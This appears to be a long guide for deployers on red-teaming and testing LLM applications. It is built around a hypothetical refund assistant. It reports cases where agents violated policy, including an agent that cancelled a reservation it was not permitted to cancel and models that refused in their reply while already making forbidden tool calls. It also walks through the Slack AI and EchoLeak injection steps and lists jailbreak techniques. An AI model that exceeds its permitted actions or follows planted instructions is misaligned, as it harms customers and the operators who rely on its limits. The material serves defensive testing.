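| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

All five models became less safe when a document contained the answer. Documents that were only on the same topic had much less effect. With these, the safety classifiers flagged about as many unsafe answers from Gemma, Llama and Ministral as they did without documents, or fewer. They flagged slightly more from Phi and clearly more only from Qwen. The 2026 results confirm that retrieval can weaken a model's safety, but suggest that harmless documents are a danger mainly for particular models. The results come from a single run of fairly small models.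 Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

Random documents made every model safer, partly because models more often replied that the documents did not contain the information. Such refusals could disappear once someone added a document that did. For example, the refund shop's assistant might decline to explain how to override fraud checks only because its index lacks the staff manual that describes the process.

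Retrieval can also disrupt attacks. An and colleagues optimised jailbreaks against Llama-3-8B without retrieval, and most failed when retrieval was added. Jailbreaks optimised with retrieved documents worked better, but their success still dropped when the attack text changed which documents the search program fetched. A deployer who replays a public list of jailbreaks against a retrieval system could therefore get a reassuring result because the attacks suit a different configuration.

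### Tools

Tools let a model act, and they expose it to text from strangers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. In one, the model acted as a medical clerk and had a tool for looking up patient records by user ID. Its system prompt included an instruction to look up only the current user's records, much like the instruction in the refund assistant's prompt to check who owns an order.

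Attackers produced more than 60,000 policy violations, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of violation. Direct attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7% of cases, compared with 27.1% for instructions hidden in data that the agent read. For forbidden actions, such as an improper purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. But the gap is large, and a chatbot with no access to outside data cannot be attacked through instructions hidden in that data.

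*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor with 13 newer models, 41 scenarios and about 272,000 attempts. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates can't be compared with the previous year's 27.1% to measure progress, because most attacks now also had to leave no sign in the agent's reply to the user. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, since participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually know less, but one who could keep adapting to the agent's replies would have an advantage that the participants lacked.

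How often attacks on a model succeeded depended on the kind of agent it was running. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a computer through its screen and 8.9% when it called tools directly. For most models tested both ways, attacks succeeded more often with direct tool calls. Changing a single setting may also make a difference. When researchers replayed a fixed set of successful attacks, 35% worked on Kimi K2 without step-by-step reasoning and 30% with it.

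A more recent benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), also shows large differences between tasks. Its model judge classified 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a rule-based check classified 15.4% that way. Neither newer nor more capable models were consistently safer. According to the model judge, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, 12.6% with GPT-5.4 and 8.4% with the small GPT-5-Nano.

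These are still simulated deployments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, reports that Gray Swan's competition has continued through August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bug bounty against agent software in production use, which should come closer to real configurations.

Extra components can help stop attackers. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% got past the simple defence in the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the final task, and defences with several steps caused the biggest bottlenecks. The difference between those figures overstates what the defences contributed, because contest organisers normally put harder puzzles at the end and some players give up.

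### Fine-tuning

Some deployers also fine-tune the model, training it further on their own examples. Goh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets unintentionally weakened models' safety. An and colleagues tested an extreme case, Zephyr, a fine-tuned version of Mistral without its safety alignment. It gave unsafe answers to 38.5% of harmful questions before they added any documents. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so even the laboratory's results for the bare model no longer apply to what the customer is running.

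### Slack AI and EchoLeak

In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor published an attack on Slack AI, which answers questions using the messages in a company's Slack workspace. The attacker, who needed an account in the workspace, posted an instruction in a public channel. The victim had stored a secret, such as a password for a software service, in a private channel. When the victim asked Slack AI about the secret, its search retrieved both the secret and the attacker's message, because the search included public channels the victim had never joined. The model then followed the instruction and wrote a link with the secret in its web address. If the victim clicked the link, the secret was sent to the attacker's server.

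The attacker never gained access to the private channel, and Slack AI showed the secret only to a user who was allowed to see it. The leak required a search that mixed private and public messages, a model that followed instructions in one of those messages, and a chat window that displayed working links. Slack first replied that searching public channels was intended behaviour. After PromptArmor published its demonstration of the attack, Slack released a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Nobody showed that an attacker had used the method.

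EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security made public in June 2025, did not require a click or an account. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and company files. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sent an email whose instructions read like advice to a human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.
2. The user later asked Copilot about a related subject, and retrieval placed the email in the model's input alongside internal documents.
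3. The model put confidential information into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed outside links, but it missed one way of writing them.
4. The user's browser loaded the image automatically. It accepted images only from approved addresses, but a Microsoft service on the approved list would pass the request on to the attacker.

Blocking any one of these steps would have stopped this version of the attack. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said that no customers had been affected. Aim Security demonstrated that the attack could work, but no victims are known. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody tried it, because a user would have had little reason to notice anything wrong.

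No test of the base model could have found the gap in Copilot's link filter or the service that forwarded requests. The refund assistant also shows its replies in a browser, so the shop needs to check whether its chat window loads images from any address the model writes.

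## Writing attacks for one's own system prompt, documents and tools

The refund shop already has a list of things its assistant must never do. Before a pipeline can test for any of them, someone has to write a request that might cause the failure and a check that detects it. The shop has to do most of this work itself, because ready-made tests don't cover its orders, emails or 30-day rule.

### Choosing risks and pass marks

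The most detailed public guidance is the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's IMDA. Version 1.0 came out in January 2026 and drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications. Under the guidelines, a team first identifies the relevant risks and sets a pass mark for each, then runs the tests, and finally examines the failures before deciding whether to release the application.

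The guidelines cover five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decision making, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. A team lists the common uses of its application, checks which risks apply to each use, and rates their severity and likelihood. A risk is more likely, for instance, when the application's output triggers an action without human approval. Data leakage and adversarial prompts clearly matter for the refund assistant, and a false promise to a customer is a form of inaccuracy. Bias is easier to miss. It isn't among the shop's six prohibitions, but an assistant that decides whose complaint to believe could treat customers differently based on their names. The shop can check by submitting the same complaint under several names.

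OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, has a top ten for LLM applications that works as a second checklist. The 2025 edition covers prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, supply-chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, unsafe handling of the model's output, excessive agency (more power than the task needs), leakage of the system prompt, weaknesses in retrieval, misinformation, and unbounded consumption of computing resources. It leaves out bias, but it includes faults that a tester might not think of from IMDA's five headings. For example, the image link that could have carried data out of Microsoft's Copilot is a case of unsafe output handling.

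IMDA wants teams to set pass marks before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. A team may change a pass mark afterwards only if it documents the evidence for doing so. For severe or irreversible harms, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", which for the worst content means no failures on the known test cases. The shop would need a hard gate for payments to the wrong person, but not for occasional off-topic replies. For other risks, a team can compare the application with a person doing the same job, with the previous version or with the base model. IMDA also tells teams to read the failures even when the score is good, because an application that is right 99% of the time may do something dangerous in the remaining 1%.

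### From base cases to a full suite

A base case turns one prohibition into a test. It specifies the data that must be in place, the customer's request and the check. Four of the shop's might look like this:

| Prohibition | Starting data | Request | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only the customer who placed the order | The order belongs to someone else | The customer says the item was a gift | No refund on that order |
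| At most €100 per order | The shop has already refunded €60 of a €120 order | The customer says the money never arrived | Total refunds on the order stay at or below €100 |
| No refund outside the return period | The purchase is 45 days old | The customer says an employee granted an extension | No refund |
| No invented rules | The policy offers no compensation for late delivery | The customer asks for confirmation of 20% compensation | The reply makes no such promise |

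Code can perform the first three checks, but the last needs a judge that can interpret text. IMDA also recommends testing a small set of legitimate requests, such as a refund for an item returned after 20 days, and counting how many the application wrongly refuses.

As good practice, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Suites of that size find common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If each prompt independently has a probability p of exposing a fault, n prompts expose it at least once with probability

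1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category. That is too low, because by this formula 10,000 prompts would reveal such a fault only 63% of the time. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts. Running that many on every change is impractical, which is one reason to enforce the most important rules in code.

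To produce more prompts from a base case, IMDA separates the attack goal (what the attacker wants) from the attack technique (how the attacker asks for it). It lists ten kinds of technique. An attacker can tell the model to ignore its instructions, disguise the request with odd spelling or encoding, set up a role play, or hide the request in a demanding puzzle. The attacker can also use flattery or urgency, supply examples in which a model complies, approach the goal over several turns, or bury the request in a long text. The last two techniques are dictating an output format with a place for the forbidden information and switching languages.

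A template expresses one technique and leaves a gap for the goal, so a short program can combine every template with every base case. Sixty base cases and ten templates make 600 prompts. In one of IMDA's case studies, Fourtitude, which supplies customer-service chatbots in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, wrote 68 questions on culture, race, religion and general safety. The testing company AIDX then used language models to generate 680 adversarial prompts from them and applied ten attack techniques. These prompts vary the wording a great deal, but they cover only the problems Fourtitude thought of when it wrote the 68 questions.

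An attacking model can do more than a template because it reads each reply and revises its next attempt. The testing company Prism Eval used such a tool on AskMax, the chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport, to test for six categories of harm chosen with the airport. The tool scored how misleading or unsafe each reply was and used the score to refine the next prompt.

Adaptive attacks make it harder to compare versions. If yesterday's version of the refund assistant withstood every attack and today's fails twice, the cause may be the new version or better attacks. The shop therefore needs a fixed set of attacks for comparing versions and new attacks for finding weaknesses, and should add each successful new attack to the fixed set. Promptfoo also advises teams to keep adding new inputs and to regenerate the old ones. Stored conversations need updating too, because the customer's third message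 may make no sense if the new version gives a different second reply.

### Testing the system prompt

The shop can write tests for each rule in its 40-line system prompt. For the return period, these would include a return requested on the last permitted day, one requested a day late, and several excuses for lateness. Tests close to the limit show whether the assistant applies the rule or just tends to agree or refuse.

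Off-topic requests need their own tests. IMDA gives the example of a retail chatbot that should explain the refund policy for a television but decline to discuss whether parents are responsible for their children's crimes. The refund assistant should do the same, though a slightly off-topic reply does the shop little harm compared with a wrong payment. It matters more whether an unrelated conversation can get the assistant to break its rules, so some tests should begin off topic and end with a refund request.

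Other tests check whether the application reveals its system prompt. IMDA cites OWASP's advice to secure system prompts but not to rely on them as critical security controls. The refund shop goes against that advice by relying on its prompt for the ownership check. If a test shows that this check fails, the shop could add a firmer sentence to the prompt, but enforcing the check with a few lines of code in the refund tool would be much better.

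IMDA suggests running the same tests with and without the system prompt to find out how much it contributes. If the application discloses more with the prompt than without it, the prompt may need a complete redesign. The shop can apply the same method to a single rule, for example by deleting the 30-day rule from a test copy and running the tests for that rule, which should now fail. If they still pass, they were not testing the rule. IMDA also recommends rerunning the full set of tests after any change to the system prompt, because a sentence that fixes one kind of failure can cause another.

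### Planted instructions and marker strings

Retrieval needs a different test design because the attack is in the document store and the customer's request can be innocent. In IMDA's procedure, the team lists every outside source the application reads, plants harmless-looking documents that contain instructions, and then sends ordinary requests that cause the application to read them.

The shop would put an email from an invented customer into a test copy of its index. Most of the email is a normal complaint about a late parcel, but it includes an instruction to treat the sender's refunds as approved. A different customer then asks about late parcels. The assistant passes if it answers the question and issues no refund. Testers must also confirm that the search component retrieved the planted email, because otherwise the assistant may have passed only because it never received the instruction.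 If retrieval is hard to reproduce, IMDA allows testers to insert the text directly into the model's input. This tests how the model responds to the instruction, but not whether the search component would retrieve it.

To test for data leakage, testers can plant a marker string, a harmless and unique piece of text that they can search for later. IMDA calls this a canary phrase. The shop invents a customer, gives her an address with a street name that exists nowhere else, and puts the address in one of her emails. Only she and the shop's staff may see the street name, so the test fails if it appears anywhere that another person could read it.

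A program can search for an exact marker string reliably and cheaply, without anyone having to judge whether a reply reveals too much. It should search everything that leaves the application, including the web addresses of links and images, since Slack AI and Copilot could both leak data through them. Testers must keep the marker out of their own requests, or the assistant may repeat it. They should also have the invented customer ask for her own address. If the assistant can't find it for her, its failure to reveal it to strangers is weak evidence that it protects data.

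The method misses leaks in which the model translates, encodes or paraphrases the information. It also misses a leak if the marker is at the bottom of an email and the assistant reveals only the top. A marker therefore works best inside the fact that needs protection, as with the street name. IMDA warns that markers can affect an application's behaviour and advises teams to use them sparingly.

IMDA suggests further tests that need no special string. Testers can label a few customer records as confidential and try to get the assistant to quote them. They can quote the beginning of a private document and see whether the assistant continues it. Or they can ask a general question about a customer and check whether the answer includes sensitive details that nobody requested.

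Leakage tests should cover every language that customers use. In another of IMDA's case studies, the security company Vulcan tested a manufacturer's internal chatbot for looking up product information. Some safeguards that held in English failed in Chinese. Retrieval made the answers more relevant but also gave the chatbot more confidential material to leak, so Vulcan recommended masking sensitive details before they enter the index.

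### Checking which tools the assistant calls

In a tool test, the tester gives the assistant a task with narrow authority and then checks what it did. Suppose a customer returns a €40 lamp within 30 days. The assistant needs to look up that order and refund €40, but has no reason to look up any other order or make another payment. In the test copy, the refund tool records each call but moves no money.

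Let R be the set of calls that the task requires, A the set of calls that it allows, and L the set of calls in the log. The assistant passes if

R ⊆ L ⊆ A,

meaning that it made every required call and none outside the permitted set. The shop must also count the refunds, because a set does not show whether the same call occurred twice. Keeping A larger than R leaves room for harmless variation, such as looking up the return policy before the order.

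Under this rule, the assistant fails if it looks up another customer's order, even if it never mentions what it found. The shop can also add a planted email to the test. The customer still asks only for the €40 refund, and any additional payment shows that the assistant followed the instruction in the email.

Tests of other agents support checking task completion separately from staying within bounds. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* describes a joint exercise in which the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran three unnamed models as agents and wrote separate correctness and safety conditions by hand for each task. The fuller study covered 12 tasks in areas such as customer service, and Singapore AISI reports that agents could complete a task and still mishandle data. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often this happens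 in general, but even one case shows why a completed refund should not count as a pass by itself.

The test environment should look real. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends realistic tasks and tools, which cause fewer tool errors and may make a model less likely to recognise a simulation. In the refund shop's test, an order named "TEST-001" could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

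### Black-box tests and intermediate steps

A black-box test checks only the application's inputs and outputs. Goh and colleagues recommend that a team expose a single API for the whole application and send all tests through it. Each test then passes through the filters and every other component, as a real conversation would, and the tests keep working when the team replaces a component.

Promptfoo's guide defines white-box testing, the opposite of black-box testing, as testing with access to the model's weights and architecture, which most deployers lack. A deployer can still see far more than an attacker, because it can log the passages the search component retrieved, the full text sent to the model, the tool calls and the filters' decisions.

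These logs help explain why a test passed. Suppose a stranger asks the refund assistant for the invented customer's address and is refused. The search component may have enforced access rights and never retrieved the email. It may also have retrieved the email, after which either the model declined to reveal the address or a filter removed it from the model's answer. A black-box test passes in all three cases, but only access control in the search component keeps the address from reaching the model. In the other two cases, a cleverer request might succeed.

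IMDA recommends testing the whole application first and then its components, either in isolation or by switching one off at a time and comparing results. Component tests help to locate a failure, and can also reveal faults behind a correct answer, such as a search that returned irrelevant documents. UK AISI likewise considers an agent's steps as important to assess as the outcome, and found that capturing the agent's reasoning helps to identify unsafe behaviour that caused no harm.

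The refund shop could base its gate on replies, payments and a few steps that are wrong in themselves, such as retrieving another customer's email, and keep the other logs for diagnosis. That way, a test wouldn't fail just because the application took a valid route that nobody foresaw.

### What a pipeline job contains

A job for the refund assistant would run roughly as follows:

1. The server builds a complete copy of the assistant from the changed files, with the production model version and settings but a test index and a refund tool that moves no money.
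2. It loads the invented customers and orders, the planted emails and the markers.
3. It sends each stored test to the application's endpoint in a new conversation, more than once where chance matters, and resets the data between tests.
4. It saves the reply, the retrieved passages, the tool calls and the exact configuration.
5. It runs the checks, using code where possible and a judge for the remaining replies.
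6. It compares the results with the pass marks and tells the pipeline whether to continue.

It is easy to forget to reset the data between tests, and a refund left over from one test could make the next request look like a duplicate. Cost also limits what a job can contain, especially when it uses attacking models, because they use a lot of text. Promptfoo estimates that a single red-team run costs from a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

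Several open tools provide parts of such a job:

| Tool | Maker | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Promptfoo, which OpenAI has bought | Generates attacks with "plugins" for different types of failure, grades the replies and runs in a pipeline |
| garak | NVIDIA | Scans a model or application with a library of ready-made attacks and detectors |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Components for disguising prompts, running multi-turn attacks and scoring replies, which testers assemble in Python |
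| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | A general framework in which testers define their own tasks, tools and scoring, including tests of agents |
| Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up | Ready-made benchmarks in "cookbooks", plus functions for red teaming |

A scanner such as garak is quick to start using and suits testing a chatbot against known attacks. PyRIT and Inspect take more programming but fit unusual applications better. Moonshot also has a pipeline version, *moonshot cicd*, which runs checks on demand or on a schedule and produces logs for audits.

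Ready-made tests are of limited use for the refund assistant's main risks. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* describes Moonshot tests that accompany IMDA's guidelines. The largest has 198,884 prompts about toxic language. The only test for adversarial prompts has 251 prompts, from version 3 of the CyberSecEval benchmark. IMDA notes that version 4 cannot test a complete application as it stands, because it relies on changing the system prompt, and the same probably applies to version 3. The only test for data leakage has 100 questions about privacy, and IMDA says it does not directly test for leakage.

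This is partly unavoidable because sensitive data differs from one application to the next, which is why IMDA does not recommend any public benchmark for data leakage. A shop could run every test in these cookbooks and still not know whether its assistant pays refunds on other people's orders. It has to write that test itself, whichever tool it chooses.

### GovTech's pilot and Litmus

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has published an unusually full account of how it built a test suite. Goh and colleagues began with a list of risks for public-sector chatbots, in three categories:

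- Undesirable content covers hateful content, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct.
- Specialised advice covers legal, financial and medical questions, because people may give unqualified advice more weight when it comes from a government chatbot.
- Political content covers domestic politics, geopolitics and policies on race or religion, on which the public service must stay neutral.

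Goh and colleagues tied definitions to Singapore law where they could. Hateful content, for example, is text that attacks people on the basis of a protected identity such as race, religion or nationality. Some risks have two levels of severity, so discriminatory language might lead to a warning, while a call for violence might lead to a ban. They advise against finer distinctions unless these lead to different countermeasures. Teams select the risks that fit their application. A team building an educational chatbot about biology, for instance, would skip the tests on medical advice.

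Each of the 1,600 basic prompts targets one risk, and Goh and colleagues recommend varying them between questions, statements and tasks. Some of the prompts are in Singlish, Singapore's local form of English, which tests written for Western users would leave out. The team then applied attack templates to produce 33,600 intermediate prompts, 21 for every basic one, and sent both sets to two chatbots that were about to open to the public. Its stated aim was a rough assessment of how well an application resists simple or common attacks by an average or reasonably knowledgeable user.

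According to Goh and colleagues, the tests revealed emerging risks early enough for the developers to deal with them before release, and stakeholders became more confident in the chatbots. That confidence is a good result only if the tests were good enough to justify it. Goh and colleagues do not publish safety scores or describe the faults, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the chatbots became.

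The pilot also left out longer conversations, multilingual prompts, images and other media, and automated red-teaming, all of which Goh and colleagues postponed. Their risk list is about what a chatbot writes, so it doesn't cover instructions planted in documents or harmful tool calls. The score also doesn't measure usefulness, which they say teams must evaluate separately.

GovTech developed the pilot into Litmus, a service for government agencies. In May 2025, GovTech Singapore's *Litmus* (2025) described it as a proof of concept that tests AI applications through a website or a pipeline. Agencies can run tests automatically on every code commit or deployment and add test cases that simulate their own users, according to GovTech Singapore's *Features & Roadmap* (2025). By January 2026, IMDA described Litmus as having 1,600 prompts, as many as the pilot's basic set, and a fourth category,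 security.

Litmus sets the default pass mark at 95% safe responses, which agencies can change. IMDA reasons that most users are harmless, a few will try something cleverer, and no application can withstand every highly creative attack. But if an agency runs all 1,600 prompts, its application can give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. The overall score is therefore of little use without IMDA's second rule, which requires investigation and mitigation after even one high-stakes failure, such as harmful advice or misleading information to citizens, whatever the score.

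The government needs automation because it has so many digital systems. GovTech's chief executive put the number at more than 2,000 in a speech reported by Thian in *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*. Most of these systems may not contain a language model, and neither the speech nor GovTech's description of Litmus gives the number of applications that use the service or the faults it has found.

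Singapore has also tried using AI agents as testers. *AI Agents* (2026), from the country's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), describes a trial with Google, lasting about four months, of agents that operate a computer. In one part, agents ran safety tests on chatbots in various languages and formats. They greatly reduced manual work, though CSA concedes that the implementation was "not entirely error free". The trial also identified indirect prompt injection as a prominent risk for computer-operating agents in general. A testing agent reads whatever the tested chatbot writes, so a team that uses one has to protect it from injection as well.

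### What people find that generated attacks miss

Several of IMDA's case studies suggest that generated prompts miss problems specific to an application. When AIDX tested a public health chatbot run by Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency, it used about 500 benchmark cases and 700 generated adversarial prompts. IMDA reports that synthetic prompts alone were not enough and that the tests had to include realistic user behaviour. For CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious WhatsApp messages, the British company Advai began with public benchmarks, including 300 samples from one and 100 from another. Advai's dataset for CheckMate contained 386 human-written prompts, some with doctored content or small changes typical of scams. IMDA calls these context-specific tests essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate, but doesn't report how many faults each method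 found.

People can also exploit something they notice during the conversation. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a contest in which experts in fields such as AI research, cybersecurity and linguistics tried to extract secret strings, or flags, from simulated applications. Working in English, one participant needed just over an hour and 58 techniques to get a flag from an application. The argument that finally worked used a phrase from the application's own instructions to claim that keeping the secret was unhelpful. In Khmer, a simple question about special words got the flag from the same application immediately.

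This is a single example, and a contest shows what determined experts can do rather than what customers usually try. An attacking model that reads each reply might have found the same argument, and a program can certainly send the Khmer question. But someone first has to think of testing in Khmer and work out which words a speaker would use.

Attacks that people discover also become material for automated tests. Discord, a chat platform, launched an assistant called Clyde in March 2023 for a small share of its communities. According to Promptfoo's guide, users soon obtained forbidden content by framing their requests as role play, including one that became known as the "grandma exploit". Discord's teams required an evaluation for every change to a prompt or workflow. Role play is now one of the techniques on IMDA's list, and any reasonable set of templates includes it.

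Automated attackers can make more attempts than most people would have the patience for. Gray Swan's Shade, for example, made 200 attempts at every scenario. The cases above suggest that people contribute most when deciding what to attack, since a program can then try many ways of reaching the goal. However, none of these cases compares people and programs on the same application with the same effort.

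Human attacks can be cheap when there are enough volunteers. Gray Swan (2025) awarded $171,800 in prizes in its spring 2025 contest with UK AISI, or less than $3 for each successful attack, not counting the organisers' costs. A small shop cannot hold such a contest, but the staff who handle its refunds every day know which stories dishonest customers tell. They could spend an afternoon trying to cheat a test copy of the assistant. Each success would give the shop a new base case to combine with all its templates.

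## Deciding whether an output is a failure

After a test runs, the pipeline has a reply, a log of tool calls and a test database that may have changed. The judge uses these to decide whether the run passed or failed. Judges differ in which of these they examine, so one judge can pass a run that another rightly fails.

### Kinds of judge

| Judge | What it examines | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
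| Exact check in code | Tool calls, payments, marker strings in anything that leaves the application | The meaning of a reply, and any failure nobody wrote a check for |
| Safety classifier | Whether a text contains hate, violence, sexual content and similar material | The deployer's own rules, and what the tools did |
| Refusal detector | Whether the reply declines the request | Whether declining was right, and what the tools did |
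| Language model with a written rubric | Any text it receives, including the tool log | Facts missing from its input |
| Human reviewer | The same material, with knowledge of the business | Little in principle, but people are slow and disagree |

Exact checks take little compute and give the same result every time, but they can raise false alarms. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) applied their checks for forbidden tool calls to 3,887 legitimate requests, and 3.8% of them triggered a check. In one flagged run, DeepSeek V3.2 had to verify a single logging setting, but it also read the whole configuration. Whether that is a false alarm depends on the deployer's rule. The refund shop fails any call outside the permitted set, so it would count this as a real failure.

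A simple text search for phrases such as "I cannot" can detect refusals. Goh and colleagues listed two alternatives, a trained classifier and a model judge, and found the model judge most effective for their two chatbots. Text search can also do well, as Cartagena and Teixeira's patterns agreed with a GPT-5.2 judge in 97.1% of cases. Of the 140 disagreements, 135 were refusals that the patterns had missed.

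AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a Singapore pilot with 17 real applications, in which model judges and human review were the two most popular methods for judging outputs. It recommends using model judges, because human review alone will not scale, but calibrating them against human judgments.

### A polite answer that breaks policy

An airline customer asks to cancel a reservation that policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends pleasantly. Im (2026) describes this case in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a study of 2,160 simulated conversations with airline and retail agents. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent changed data when it should have refused. Im then gave several model judges the full transcripts and tool calls, some with the policy document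 and some without. For comparison, a simple rule checked whether the task called for a database change and whether one had occurred.

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule without a model | 0 | 2 |

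The rule had an advantage because it used the benchmark's information about whether a change was due. A deployer has the same information for the tests it writes, because each base case specifies whether a refund is due. But the rule checks only whether the agent made a change and whether one was due. In 53 conversations, people judged that the agent made the wrong decision about changing data, and the rule missed 29 of these. In 25 of the 29, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

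Adding the whole policy made the strongest judge mark most of the correct conversations as failures. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite error. Its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, caught only 26.1% of policy violations when given a company's full set of policies. It caught 69.6% when given a short contract for each question, listing what the reply had to include and avoid. With these contracts, it wrongly flagged only 4.7% of acceptable replies.

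A deployer should therefore write a rubric for each test instead of asking the judge to work out which policies apply. For the refund shop's test about late delivery, the rubric could require that the reply say the policy offers no compensation and not promise any.

Some policies are too vague for any judge to apply reliably. Im's two human labellers read the same policy documents but agreed on compliance in 65.0% of conversations, and in 74.2% after they met to settle their criteria. If a shop's staff disagree that often about its rules, the shop should clarify the rules before concluding that the judge is inaccurate.

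### A refusal in words and a forbidden action

In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but in the same run it queried patient records and exported a document with forbidden settings. A refusal detector would have passed this run, and so would a person who read only the reply.

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six commercial and open models with simulated tools in fields such as finance and law. Even with a system prompt that stressed safety, they counted 219 runs, out of about 4,500 attacks, in which the model refused in its final reply but had already made a forbidden call. A prompt that encouraged tool use made the problem much worse for GPT-5.2, which made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused. Some models may have read the data and then withheld it. That would be a partial success for a system that only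 reads data, but if the assistant has issued a refund, refusing afterwards does not return the money.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in plain chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. A chat-only test would have counted all of these as safe. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) concludes that a written refusal does not prove that the model withheld the call. The shop therefore has to check the tool log even when the reply looks like a clear refusal.

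### A kind reply where policy requires a person

Suppose a customer asks about a refund and adds that they want to hurt themselves. The shop's policy is to hand such conversations to staff, but the assistant replies kindly, gives a helpline number and continues the conversation. A safety classifier would probably pass the reply, as in a similar case that Goh and colleagues describe.

Their remedy is to use refusal as a stand-in for safety, which works less well when the policy is to hand the customer over to a person. The detector would pass "I can't help with that", even though it leaves the customer with nobody to help them. The shop should check the chat system's log to confirm that the customer was transferred, and use a model judge or a person to check that the last message before the transfer was considerate.

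Failures to hand over are common enough to test separately. Liu and colleagues included 182 requests that required a switch to another route, such as a human agent, while other company rules also applied. Error rates on these requests, as scored by their judge, ranged from 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

### How often model judges agree with people

The simplest measure of a judge is how often it agrees with people, but this does not show whether it tends to miss failures or flag acceptable replies. To see that, a team needs both sensitivity, the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of acceptable replies that it passes.

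Judges in recent studies erred in opposite directions. *SARSteer* (2025) tested models that accept audio, and *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested agents with memory. Their judges rarely missed an unsafe reply but often flagged a safe one. Misses outnumbered false alarms in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), which varied the tense and language of harmful requests, and also for Liu and colleagues' judge when it used contracts. The sensitivity and specificity in the table are derived from the published results.

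| Study | Labelled items | Agreement | False alarms | Misses | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 90.8% | 43 | 3 | 98% | 86% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 855 | 86.7% | 112 | 2 | 99% | 84% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 86.7% | 10 | 26 | 87% | 87% |
| Liu and colleagues | 200 | 80.5% | 4 | 35 | 70% | 95% |

Two of these judges have the same agreement, but nearly all of one judge's mistakes were too strict, while most of the other's were too lenient. Published error rates can also mislead. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6% and explains that the judge misses one violation in ten, but that rate is 26 missed violations divided by all 270 responses. The judge missed about 13% of the real violations.

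No judge can agree with everyone, because people disagree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judge using a fixed rubric agreed with human raters 86.7% of the time, and pairs of human raters agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Agreement is harder when the distinctions are finer. For example, the human rater who often disagreed with Gupta and Tanwisuth's automatic labels had to choose among six types of response.

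Automatic judges do much worse on the outputs of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit in which people labelled 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the published counts, they considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. On a balanced subset, where guessing would be right half the time, four widely used safety judges scored only slightly better than chance.

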